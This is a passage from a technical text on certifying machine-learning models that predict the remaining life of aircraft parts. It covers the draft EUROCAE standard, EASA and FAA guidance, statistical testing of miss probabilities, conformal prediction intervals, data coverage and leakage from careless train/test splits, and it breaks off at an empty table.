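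*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still unpublished on 2 October 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to interpret the standard without them.

The first issue of the standard will apply to models that developers train offline with supervised learning and then leave unchanged in service. The highest design assurance level it covers is C, so developers cannot use it if the functional hazard assessment gives level A or B. It also excludes information security and human factors, but the committees are preparing separate reports on both.

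A brake model trained on past data fits this description if it runs on the aircraft. It is less clear whether a model on an airline's server does, because the slides list two domains, airborne systems and air traffic systems, and a maintenance server belongs to neither. An applicant could still propose the standard by analogy, as Gros and colleagues did with the air traffic software standard DO-278A.

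The draft centers on the "machine learning constituent", which consists of one or more trained models and the data processing they need to run. Developers treat it as a single unit for assurance. In the brake study, the constituent would include all 200 networks, the code that prepares their inputs and the code that averages their outputs. A constituent may contain several items, for example if the networks run on a separate processor, or it may be part of one item, such as a program that also does other things.

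Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the constituent fits between the existing standards:

- **Above it, ARP4754B** still governs the system. Engineers use it to decide what the constituent has to do and to set its assurance level, with the usual safety assessment.
- **Within it, the new life cycle** covers the constituent's requirements and architecture, data management, and the design and training of the model. Validation checks that the requirements are right, and verification checks that the data and the model meet them.
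- **Below it, DO-178C and DO-254** still govern the software and hardware that run the model, without changes.

A model's performance can degrade between these layers. If the description of the trained network given to a programmer already contains rounded weights, the program can match it perfectly and pass its DO-178C tests even though the rounding has made the estimates worse. Before starting item development, the developer therefore has to check that the model will keep its performance on the actual system, and then assess it again after integration.

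The slides are also relevant to the dispute over whether a model's error rate belongs in a fault tree. The committees treat a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified, while the supporting hardware has random failures. This looks like the traditional view that software has no failure rate. But the committees also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. A brake model could then count as correct despite some late predictions, if they stay within the limit in its requirements. Choosing that limit is therefore a safety decision, and the people doing the hazard assessment should be involved.

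The draft and EASA's guidance both use the W shape, the constituent and learning assurance, and both stop at Level C for now. EASA's guidance is wider because it also covers ethics, security and the human user. EASA would like to recognise the standard if it remains applicable to both aircraft and air traffic systems, covers the whole path from requirements to integration, and reflects experience from many kinds of project. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025, EASA's main worry was that ED-324 would come too late for the agency's rulemaking. The delay since then has made that worry more reasonable.

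### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) contains principles but no detailed certification rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise seven of the principles. Developers should work within the existing safety framework and propose new methods only where existing ones are clearly insufficient. They should start with narrow, less critical functions, for example at Level D. The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and will concentrate on learned AI at first. That suits most prognostic models, although an airline that retrains its model every year would have to justify each new version.

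When a project raises new questions, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to agree on how to show compliance. (These are unrelated to the numbered issue papers that change MSG-3.) The main precedent is a Level D function from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. It recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot with a small neural network instead of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins described the network and its operating domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA accepted this as the basis for a method of compliance, but gave no relief on the grounds that the network was only a software component.

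The Collins precedent is encouraging for prognosis, but Collins had a conventional algorithm that could presumably calculate the right answer for any test input. No such algorithm exists for the remaining life of a brake, so the developer has only as many correct answers as there are complete brake histories.

The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on the development process more than on the finished model. At meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics for which it expects applicants to set requirements and provide evidence:

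- precision, or how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operating domain;
- expected error when the model makes predictions in use;
- level of confidence, a statistical measure of how good an output is;
- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when an input changes slightly;
- data completeness, meaning that the data cover all valid inputs.

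The two-neuron network from the previous section shows the value of examining the model directly. It predicts 140 flights at 10 per cent thickness and 188 at 2 per cent, so in that range each per cent of carbon lost adds six flights to the predicted life. Structural coverage did not reveal this mistake, but a sensitivity requirement would, because the estimate should never rise as the brake's carbon gets thinner.

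A good argument for controlling the process as well is that the FAA's measurements would probably not reveal labelling errors, such as cracked gears recorded as healthy, if the test data contain them too. Only someone who checks how the labels were made is likely to find them. An applicant in both markets will probably have to provide both kinds of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues advise developing learned components modularly, so that they can satisfy the stricter authority on each point.

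They also recommend joint pilot projects and greater use of the agreement under which the FAA and EASA recognise each other's findings. The agencies later announced, in June 2026, regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*. The announced topics do not include maintenance predictions.

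## Setting performance requirements and testing them statistically

The safety assessment limits p, the probability that the prognostic function gives no timely warning of damage. The developer has to turn this limit into a requirement on the trained model and show by testing that the model meets it. For the gear in the earlier example, after allowing for silent failures of the data link and server, the model may miss at most one in 2,000 damaged gears (5 × 10⁻⁴). Part of p may also have to cover planners overlooking an alert.

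Engineers can't test this number until they have defined a timely warning. A complete requirement might read: "For gears within the operating domain, the probability that the model raises no alert at least 30 flight hours before the damage limit shall be below 5 × 10⁻⁴." The 30-hour lead time has to cover the wait for the next data review and the time needed to get a part and a place in the hangar. *Assessing the Impact of Metrics on the Choice of Prognostic Methodologies* (Bieber, Verhagen and Santos, 2024) assumes that an airline needs 40 flights' notice, or ten days at four flights a day.

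The requirement counts misses per damaged gear rather than per flight hour, because the model can only miss damage that exists. Durand and colleagues similarly count failures per approach for their runway detector, which works only during the approach. Their hazard assessment allowed one failure in 10,000 approaches, but they estimated 58 in 10,000 in a demonstration that they deliberately stopped early. They suggest, as one remedy, using the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway. The developer of a prognostic model could likewise limit it to the kinds of damage it predicts well and keep the inspection for the rest.

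### Average error and late predictions

Most research papers on prognosis report an average error instead. Let r be the true remaining life at some moment, r̂ the prediction and d = r̂ − r the error, so that a positive d is a late prediction. Over N predictions, the root-mean-square error is

RMSE = √( (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N ).

This treats a prediction that is 20 flights late the same as one that is 20 flights early. An asymmetric score penalises the late one more. The best-known example comes from a 2008 prognostics competition and adds up the following penalty over all predictions:

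- e^(−d/13) − 1 if the prediction is early (d < 0)
- e^(d/10) − 1 if it is late or exact (d ≥ 0)

Being 20 flights late costs 6.4 points, and being 20 flights early costs 3.7.

Two other measures take account of when the error occurs. In the *α-λ accuracy test*, a prediction passes if it is within a fraction α of the true remaining life at a chosen point:

(1 − α) · r ≤ r̂ ≤ (1 + α) · r at time t_P + λ(T − t_P),

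where t_P is the time of the first prediction and T the end of life. With λ = 0.5, the test falls halfway between the two. The permitted error shrinks as the end approaches.

The *prognostic horizon* is the time left when the predictions become dependable. Bieber and colleagues define it as T − t_s, where t_s is the earliest time from which every prediction stays within a fixed error bound. An older definition sets t_s at the first prediction within that bound, even if later ones fall outside it.

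Suppose two models predict the life of the same pump at five moments:

| True flights remaining | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 205 | 170 |
| 150 | 145 | 125 |
| 100 | 105 | 85 |
| 50 | 58 | 45 |
| 10 | 30 | 9 |

The airline removes the pump when the estimate falls to 20 flights or fewer, and needs 10 flights' notice.

| Measure | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 10 flights | 19 flights |
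| Asymmetric score (lower is better) | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| α-λ test passed, with α = 0.2 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Prognostic horizon within ±10 flights, older definition | 200 flights | 50 flights |
| Prognostic horizon within ±10 flights, Bieber and colleagues | None | 50 flights |
| Alert with 10 flights left | No | Yes |

Model X has about half the average error of Model Y, but with Model X the pump fails in service. Model X also gets the better asymmetric score, because Model Y's large but harmless early errors at the start of life add up. Under the older definition of the horizon, Model X looks excellent because its first prediction happened to be close.

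Bieber and colleagues found a similar conflict in data from a real aircraft's pumps. They compared eleven combinations of data preparation and learning method. The one with the lowest mean squared error had a prognostic horizon of about 10 cycles. The one with the longest horizon, about 224 cycles, had a 20 per cent higher error and did worst on the α-λ test. None of the eleven was accurate enough to be useful. On the simplest of their simulated engine data sets, however, the model with the lowest error also had the longest horizon. Average error is still useful for choosing between versions during development, but a developer shouldn't use it as the acceptance criterion for a safety requirement.

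### Counting missed warnings

It is simpler to measure the dangerous event itself. For each degrading unit i, let T_i be the end of its life, A_i the time of the first alert and L the required lead time. The model misses the unit if

A_i > T_i − L,

or if it never raises an alert. With m misses among n units, the estimate of p is m/n. If a later, more optimistic prediction can cancel an alert, A_i should be the start of the last alert that nobody cancelled.

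A model that raises an alert on every flight would never miss a failing unit, so the developer also needs a limit on early removals. Inspection methods have the same problem. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021), a NASA guide to testing such methods, notes that an inspector who calls everything a flaw finds 100 per cent of the flaws. The tests it describes therefore also include unflawed specimens, and its examples require a false-call rate below 1 per cent. For a prognostic model, suitable measures would be the number of alerts per 1,000 flight hours on sound parts and the average remaining life of removed parts.

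### How many units a test needs

Suppose the true miss probability is p and the developer tests n independent units. The chance of seeing no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5 per cent or less and the test still produces no miss, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss probability is below p. The condition is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, n is roughly 3/p.

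| Miss probability to be shown | Units needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0005 | 5,990 |

A single miss fails the test. To allow one miss, a developer has to decide that in advance and test more units, 46 instead of 29 for p = 0.1.

The first row is feasible for the hydraulic pump in the earlier example, where p could be as high as 0.1 without a fallback task. Wear begins once in 10,000 hours, so 50 aircraft, each with two pumps and flying 3,000 hours a year, would produce about 30 worn pumps a year. Gear damage begins once in 100,000 hours, so collecting 5,990 damaged gears would take about 600 million flight hours. An airline would also have to find out when each gear would have reached its limit, which it cannot do if it removes the gear at the first alert.

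Simulation can supply more test cases. Durand and colleagues use an algorithm that concentrates simulated tests near the boundary between success and failure, so it needs far fewer tests than random sampling. They would then fly some of the selected cases to check the simulator. A developer could simulate thousands of cracked gears in the same way, but would need real cracked gears to check the simulated vibration.

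### Why one engine counts once

Suppose a model follows 99 engines over 200 flights each, and all of its 19,800 predictions are acceptable. If the predictions were independent, this result would put the probability of a bad prediction below 0.015 per cent. But the 200 predictions for one engine all concern the same parts, with the same manufacturing flaws and much the same routes. If the model is wrong about how that engine wears, it will probably be wrong on many flights in a row. For missed warnings, the sample is therefore 99 engines, and finding no misses among them shows only that the probability of a miss per engine is below about 3 per cent.

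Engineers who test inspection methods have long followed the rule that k inspections of n cracks are not equivalent to inspecting n × k different cracks. AFGROW's *Design of NDI Capability Demonstrations*, part of an online handbook on damage-tolerant design, explains that repeated inspections only give information about the chance of finding those particular cracks. If an inspector misses one of 29 cracks, according to AFGROW's *Sample Size Requirements*, the tester may not inspect the same set again and count the results as a sample of 58.

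Different units may not be independent either. A test of eleven brakes, as in the brake study, could show at best that p is below 24 per cent, and only if it had no misses and the brakes were independent. Most of that study's brakes came from three aircraft, so even this bound is probably optimistic.

Whole structures are even harder to test statistically. Salinas-Camus, Carpentier and Eleftheroglou (2026), in *Probabilistic system-level prognostics in aerospace applications*, note that certification of a civil aircraft typically includes only two full-scale structural tests, one of them a fatigue test. A timely warning in that one fatigue test would show only that p is below 95 per cent. Because training data are also scarce, the researchers train the model on small specimens and then adapt its predictions using a single history of the larger component. This helps to build a model, but it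 doesn't add independent tests of the model on complete structures.

### The 90/95 rule for inspections

Aerospace engineers already accept modest statistical evidence for methods that protect against fatal failures. NASA requires inspections of fracture-critical metal parts in crewed spacecraft to find at least 90 per cent of flaws of a given size, with 95 per cent confidence. Koshti and colleagues explain that one way to show this is to prepare 29 specimens with flaws of that size and detect every flaw. The first row of the table also lists 29 because the calculation is the same.

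If a trained model replaces a 90/95 inspection, p ≤ 0.1 is a reasonable starting point for its requirement. But the inspection's 90 per cent applies at the target flaw size, and inspectors usually find larger flaws more often. A flaw may also grow slowly enough for several inspections to take place before it becomes dangerous. For a fair comparison, the developer would have to calculate the probability that the whole series of inspections misses a flaw, which could be well below one in ten.

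Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* relates the rule to the 10⁻⁹ limit for catastrophic failures. A 90/95 inspection may miss one flaw in ten, so a single inspection reduces the probability of failure only about tenfold. The gearbox calculation used the same reduction for a fallback task that catches 90 per cent of damaged gears. The rest of the reduction had to come from the rarity of the damage and from the prognostic function.

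Inspection specialists have also looked for ways to use fewer specimens. The method of Koshti and colleagues can work with fewer than 29 flaws because it uses the strength of each signal, not just whether the inspector found the flaw, but the engineer has to assume a statistical distribution for the signals and check that they grow with flaw size. A prognostic developer could similarly fit a distribution to the late errors of 20 engines and estimate how often a dangerously late one would occur. That estimate would be fragile because it depends on the extreme end of the distribution, where 20 engines provide almost no data.

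### Butler and Finelli on ultra-reliable software

Butler and Finelli of NASA make the best-known case against proving very high reliability by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They accept that software does not wear out, but argue that its errors appear at random because its inputs vary at random. If the probability of failure on each input is p, the probability of at least one failure in n inputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

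If a system is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight, a test of one copy would run on average for more than a million years before the first failure, and a test of 10,000 copies would run for 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. For one experimental program, the calculated time to find the 23rd bug alone was 340,000 years.

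They also reject multiplying the failure rates of several separately written programs. In an experiment they cite, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict. Ruling out rare shared errors would take about as much testing as a single ultra-reliable program would need.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A prognostic model may make only one prediction per flight, and a computer can run it in milliseconds, but there is too little data to test it this way. Testing for 1.3 years at a tenth of a second per input requires about 420 million inputs with known correct answers, and there are nowhere near that many independent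 run-to-failure records.

Their argument rules out demonstrating 10⁻⁹ by testing a trained model alone, but not demonstrating p = 0.1 for a pump. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Ashmore also warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible. Prognosis for a part with a mild failure condition seems a good case for measurement, because the necessary sample is small enough to collect.

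### What a generalisation bound adds

The simplest of the generalisation bounds that EASA asks for in learning assurance applies to one finished model and n independent test units. With 95 per cent confidence,

true miss probability ≤ observed miss rate + √( ln 20 / 2n ).

For 99 engines without a miss, the bound is 12 per cent. The earlier calculation gave 3 per cent for the same evidence, so the bound adds nothing here. It is looser because the same margin has to hold for any observed miss rate.

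Other bounds use the training data, so the developer would not have to set units aside for testing. However, training picks parameters that happen to fit those data, so the bound has to allow for that. A basic version replaces ln 20 with ln 20 + ln M, where M is the number of different models that training could have produced. The small brake network described earlier has 81 weights and constants. If each is stored in 8 bits, M is 2⁶⁴⁸. With 100 training engines, the margin is then 150 per cent, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 22,600 engines. Tighter bounds exist, but the basic version shows why even a small network can be too flexible for the available records.

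A bound also depends on the inputs in service coming from the distribution identified during development. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call this an essential prerequisite in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, their report on a joint project of EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops learned systems for aircraft. A bound calculated from short-haul engines, for example, may not hold for engines flying from dusty desert airports.

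They also warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control the process carefully. Suppose a developer tests ten models on 29 units, and each model misses one unit in ten on average. Each model has about a 5 per cent chance of finishing the test without a miss. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one does so would be 38 per cent. If the developer reported only that model, the guarantee would not hold, even though every calculation was correct.

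### Prediction intervals

A model can also give an uncertainty interval with each prediction. If Model X had given its last estimate as 30 flights, plus or minus 25, the planner would have known that the pump might have only five flights left. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (2026) recommends ordering a removal when the lower end of the interval crosses the safety threshold, without waiting for the estimate itself to cross it. In its tests, the intervals were wide early in a compressor's life and narrowed towards the end.

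This rule is only as reliable as the intervals. The network ensemble in the brake study produced 95 per cent intervals that contained the true life only 83 per cent of the time. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025), the 95 per cent intervals contained the true life between 93.5 and 95.2 per cent of the time on C-MAPSS, a widely used collection of simulated engine records from NASA. But the method doesn't guarantee the same coverage on other data.

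Conformal prediction comes with a guarantee and works with any model. The developer sets aside some units for calibration and widens the model's intervals according to its errors on them. For example, the developer could take 19 engines not used in training and find the largest late error the model made on each over the last 100 flights. If the largest of these 19 errors is 25 flights, the developer subtracts 25 from every future prediction to get a lower limit on remaining life.

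Now a twentieth engine arrives. If it is no different in kind from the others, its largest late error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. The chance that it is the worst is therefore one in 20, and the lower limit holds throughout the last 100 flights with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This needs no assumption about the model or the shape of the error distribution. In general, for n calibration units and a permitted error rate ε, the amount to subtract is the k-th smallest error, where

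k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

If k is greater than n, no finite limit can provide the guarantee. Guaranteeing an error rate of 5 per cent therefore requires at least 19 units, and 0.1 per cent requires at least 999.

Under the earlier formula, showing a miss probability of at most 5 per cent takes 59 units without a miss, and showing 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. Conformal prediction needs fewer because its usual guarantee is weaker. As *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) explains, that guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. An airline relies on only one set, and an unlucky set can give poor coverage. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage for a fixed calibration set. If the developer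 uses the worst of n errors as the bound, the chance that the true coverage is below c is cⁿ. With 19 engines, the chance that it is below 90 per cent is 13.5 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent requires 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which again means 29 engines. Conformal prediction therefore doesn't reduce the number of engines needed for a given level of confidence.

Coverage is also an average over cases, which *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) calls marginal coverage. If a developer calibrates on predictions from the whole life of each engine, the intervals could contain the true value for the first 90 per cent of every life and miss it for the rest. Coverage would then be 90 per cent, but every warning could be late. Taking one error per engine from the last 100 flights, as in the example, avoids this.

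In *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Remaining Useful Lifetime Estimation*, Javanmardi and Hüllermeier (2022) tested five variants of the method on C-MAPSS, using two kinds of model and 15 random splits of the training engines. The basic variant adds the same margin to every prediction, which wastes engine life when the prediction is easy. The variant that trains the model to predict a low and a high value, then adjusts both by conformal calibration, gave the narrowest intervals on average. Variants that give more weight to calibration readings from a similar time in an engine's life had the best average coverage.

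All readings from one engine stayed on the same side of the data split, but calibration used the individual readings. In the smaller data sets, about ten engines supplied all the calibration readings. By the ranking argument, ten engines can guarantee coverage of at most 10 in 11, or 91 per cent, for a new engine, however many readings each one has.

The ranking argument also depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the units carries no information, so the twentieth engine must be as likely to come first as last. Javanmardi and Hüllermeier note that data recorded over time will probably violate this assumption. The weighted variants reduce the effect of the violation, but their guarantee is weaker. In service, a new route, a new overhaul method or a type of fault missing from the records could break the assumption for a whole fleet at once.

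In *Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Remaining Useful Life Prediction Based on Conformal Prediction*, the uncalibrated model was severely overconfident, and calibration corrected this by widening the intervals, most of all for bearings that wore irregularly. Yang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Empirical Calibration and Conditional-Reliability Diagnostics for Bearing RUL Prediction under Operating-Regime Shift*, used ten bearings whose load and speed changed over time, and held out whole combinations of load and speed for testing. They warn that a convenient test with mixed data can hide the loss of accuracy and coverage under new conditions. In a mixed test, the calibration data already contain the test loads and speeds, so the intervals can look reliable even if they would fail on an aircraft flying a different route.

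## Data coverage: which conditions and faults the records represent

A test result holds only for units like those tested, so the developer has to state in the operating domain which conditions and faults the model is meant to handle, then show that the records cover them.

### An operating domain for a hydraulic pump

EASA expects an applicant to describe the conditions in which the whole system operates, then define a more detailed domain for the machine learning constituent, with a range and a distribution for each parameter. The applicant traces the constituent's parameters to the system's parameters where applicable, under objective DA-03 of EASA's concept paper.

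Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not tell developers how to write these descriptions. They propose using tables and try the method on a collision avoidance system. The table below uses invented values to apply the same idea to a prognostic model of a hydraulic pump.

| Part of the domain | System | Trained model |
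|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | Short- and medium-haul flights worldwide | Flights of 0.5 to 5 hours; temperate, hot, cold and dusty climates |
| Aircraft and sensor configuration | One aircraft type | Two pump part numbers; one version of the pressure sensor, read once a second |
| Maintenance history | New and overhauled pumps | Zero, one or two overhauls; up to 8,000 hours since the last one |
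| Fault types | Gradual loss of pressure | Normal wear, seal leakage and wear from dirty fluid, but not shaft fracture |

The distributions matter as much as the ranges. A fleet that mostly flies 45-minute hops and one that mostly flies four-hour routes can both have flight times ranging from 0.5 to 5 hours, but their pumps may wear differently.

The last row makes prognosis harder than many other learned functions. A computer can check the length of a flight or the version of a sensor, but nobody knows for certain which fault a pump has until a mechanic opens it. A fault excluded from the domain can also still occur. For example, the model in the table does not cover shaft fracture, so the airline needs another safeguard against it.

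### Completeness and representativeness

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report intended partly for the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) call a data set complete if it has enough records for the valid combinations of the domain's characteristics. They call it representative if those characteristics occur in the same proportions as in the population that the data stand for.

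Suppose a developer has 40 test records of worn pumps and sorts them by fault and maintenance history. The percentages are each group's share of the worn pumps in service.

| | Never overhauled | Overhauled |
|---|---|---|
| Normal wear | 24 records (50%) | 10 records (28%) |
| Dirty fluid | 6 records (10%) | **0 records** (12%) |

Checking one characteristic at a time would miss the gap, which appears only when the two are combined. The developer has 34 records of normal wear and 6 of dirty fluid, and 30 pumps without an overhaul and 10 with one.

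If the model misses none of the 40 pumps, the usual calculation gives a miss probability below about 7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But if it misses every overhauled pump with dirty fluid, the true probability is at least 12 per cent, which is more than the 10 per cent that the safety assessment allowed for the pump without a fallback task.

Summary figures can also obscure the gap. Agogino and colleagues mention a "coverage ratio", which measures how much of a data set belongs to the operating domain. All 40 pumps belong to that domain, so this ratio would be 100 per cent despite the empty cell. A developer should also report the share of cells that contain enough records.

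A data set can also be complete without being representative. Suppose the developer finds ten pumps for each cell, and the model misses one never-overhauled pump with dirty fluid and two overhauled ones. The raw miss rate is 3 in 40, or 7.5 per cent. Weighting each cell by its share in service gives

0.10 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 3.4 per cent.

The raw figure is too high because half the test pumps have a fault that is much less common in service. The weighted figure is a better estimate for the fleet if the shares are right and stay the same. The rates for single cells are still worth reporting, because an airline that often has dirty fluid will get worse results than the average.

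### What the MLEAP project recommended

The small table leaves out most of the domain. Three fault types, three overhaul histories, two part numbers and four climates make 72 cells. Showing a miss probability below 10 per cent in each cell separately would take 29 worn pumps per cell, or 2,088 in total. The 50-aircraft fleet in the earlier sample-size example produces about 30 worn pumps a year, so collecting them would take about 70 years. The developer therefore has to merge cells, perhaps by arguing that climate makes no difference to seal leakage. Each merger is an engineering assumption that the authority can ask the developer to justify.

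Software tools give limited help with this. *MLEAP*, the May 2024 final report of EASA's research project on learning assurance, reviews methods for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data. The contractors identified more than fifteen factors that influence these properties and drew up a grid for selecting applicable methods. They tried the methods on small data sets, then larger ones, and finally aviation tasks.

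Researchers found that no single method was enough and that experts had to interpret the results carefully. Hardly any tools measure completeness or representativeness directly, so developers have to build indicators from related quantities, such as the similarity between records or their entropy, a measure of how varied the data are.

The project recommends working from both the operating domain and the trained model. The domain sets the data requirements before anyone collects data. For the pump, these would include records of overhauled pumps with dirty fluid. If the trained model then does badly on long flights even though that part of the table is full, the developer may need to collect more records there or divide the cells more finely.

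The contractors also describe a necessary trade-off between matching the real proportions and covering rare cases, since a model needs extra examples of a rare case to learn it properly. One reasonable approach is to add rare faults to the training data and weight the test results by how often each fault occurs in service.

EASA intends to use the findings in its rulemaking on AI, but they are only a starting point for prognosis. The aviation tasks were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in images and avoiding collisions, and none involved estimating remaining life. The report warns that an objective measurement would require knowing the full extent and distribution of what happens in service. For a pump, this means knowing how pumps fail and how often, which the developer is usually still trying to find out.

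### Why so few records end in a failure

Good maintenance prevents most failures, so even a long service history contains few. For *An Industrial PHM Framework Aimed at Condition-Based Maintenance and Fleet Management*, Baldo (2026) had access to more than ten years of data from 22 military jet trainers, with over 25,000 flight hours. The study focused on the hydraulic actuator that moves the horizontal tail. Only one of these actuators had three unscheduled removals, and none had more.

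Baldo predicted unscheduled removals as a whole because there were too few to treat each fault type separately, and the handwritten equipment records often gave no clear reason for a removal. This is sensible for planning spare parts, but it would merge all the fault types into one row of a coverage table, so readers couldn't tell how many kinds of fault the model had learned from.

Most of the removals also came early in an actuator's life. Baldo attributes many of these to causes that involve no gradual wear, such as installation problems, and excluded them from the analysis. A model of gradual wear cannot forecast such removals, so they should fall outside the domain, and the safety assessment should deal with them separately.

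Many histories are censored, meaning they end while the part is still sound, for instance because the airline replaces it at a fixed interval. Dropping these histories, as the brake study did, can bias a model in either direction.

Suppose four pumps would last 600, 900, 1,500 and 2,000 flights, an average of 1,250. If the airline replaces every pump at 1,000 flights, only the first two histories end in failure. Their average life is 750 flights, so a model trained on them alone will tend to predict failure too early. Now suppose there is no fixed limit, but inspectors remove the two fastest-wearing pumps at 500 flights. Only the histories of 1,500 and 2,000 flights then end in failure, and a model trained on them alone will tend to predict failure too late. A developer therefore needs to know why records stop before dropping any of them.

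It is usually better to keep records of parts that were replaced before they failed. If an airline replaced a working pump at 1,000 flights, that is evidence that the pump would have lasted longer, and survival analysis can use it in training. The record is less useful for testing, because it can show that a forecast of 700 flights was too short but not whether a forecast of 1,300 was too long.

### Repairs and parts that change aircraft

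Repairs complicate the records further. An overhaul may replace a pump's seals but leave its housing, so it removes only some of the wear. If the data contain only hours since new, a freshly overhauled pump can look the same as one about to fail, while hours since overhaul alone make the old housing look new. The model needs both numbers and a record of what the workshop did.

Baldo built indicators that add up an actuator's use flight by flight, and measured how much each one grew between removals. In effect, this treats the actuator as new after each repair. That may be accurate enough for worn seals, but less so for fatigue in a part the workshop does not replace.

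A repaired actuator also often goes back into service on a different aircraft. Baldo had to follow each actuator's serial number through the equipment records and join the flight data from every aircraft that had carried the actuator. Finding and collecting the data took more than half of the three-year project. A mistake at this stage can assign one actuator's wear history to another, and the resulting record may look normal.

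### Laboratory and simulated failures

When failures in service are scarce, developers turn to test rigs, simulators and similar equipment. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (2025), a review of learning methods in prognostics, describes another response, domain generalisation, which is a group of methods for training a model to learn patterns that hold across several kinds of equipment or conditions. These methods may produce a better model, but they don't fill an empty cell in the test data, because only records from that cell can show whether the generalisation worked.

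Laboratory data often come from better sensors than an aircraft has, and engineers can choose what a rig measures and how often. The trainers' recording system was designed for tracking structural fatigue and stored data only when a monitored value changed by a set amount, which could leave gaps of minutes. The tail position was the only reading tied directly to the actuator, so a model trained on hydraulic pressures from a rig would have lacked its inputs on these aircraft.

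Simulated records have different gaps. According to *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025), the simplest part of the C-MAPSS engine data has 100 training engines, one operating condition and one fault mode. The most varied part has 249 training engines, six conditions and two fault modes. A good score on the simplest part is therefore evidence for only one combination of operating condition and fault mode. The newer N-CMAPSS data simulate whole flights, with climb, cruise and descent, while the older data cover only cruise, but in both the engines can fail only in ways that somebody has programmed.

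### Splitting the records by unit

A developer can also spoil good records by dividing them badly into training and test sets. Many prognostic models take a window of consecutive flights as input, for example flights 1 to 30, then flights 2 to 31. Neighbouring windows in this example share 29 flights. If a program assigns windows to the two sets at random, the test set will be full of near-copies of the training data. This is a form of leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the model during training.

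*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of careless splitting on three public data sets, including C-MAPSS. Careless splitting could raise the measured accuracy of classifying a machine's condition to 99.9 per cent, when the genuine accuracy was 20 to 60 per cent. The paper's remedy is to cut the recordings into separate blocks of time and keep each block on one side of the split. The two sides then share no flights, but both can still contain blocks from the same engine, so the result is weak evidence of how a model would perform on a new engine.

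Engineers who diagnose bearing faults have studied this second problem more closely. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model can learn to identify an individual bearing and associate it with its fault, without learning what the fault looks like in general. In earlier studies that separated the data more strictly, accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 40 to 60 per cent. Of 55 papers published between 2020 and 2024, only six used a rigorous data split.

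Strict splitting also leaves fewer bearings for training, which could explain the fall by itself. To control for this, Vieira and colleagues kept one trained model fixed and changed only the test data. The model still did worse on new bearings than on bearings from its training set, so the leakage was real. They also found that the number of different bearings in training was decisive for performance on new ones. Their work concerns diagnosis, but a remaining-life model can memorise a unit in the same way, and would then also memorise how long that unit lasted.

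For parts that move between aircraft in a fleet, the developer should split the records by part serial number. Splitting by aircraft would not be enough for the trainers, because the same actuator could have flown on an aircraft in the training set and later on one in the test set.

Splitting the records by unit tests the model on new parts whose fault types are already in the training data. To measure its performance on a new fault type, the developer has to keep every record of one fault type out of training and test on those records alone.

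### Withholding each engine fault in turn

*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on 99 simulated engines from N-CMAPSS, covering 7,473 flights. For each flight, the model receives the average reading of each of 13 sensors during cruise. The model is a tree of readable rules of the form "if this temperature is high and that pressure is low". The rules estimate the health of the fan, compressors and turbines, then convert it into damage and then into remaining life.

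| Test | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
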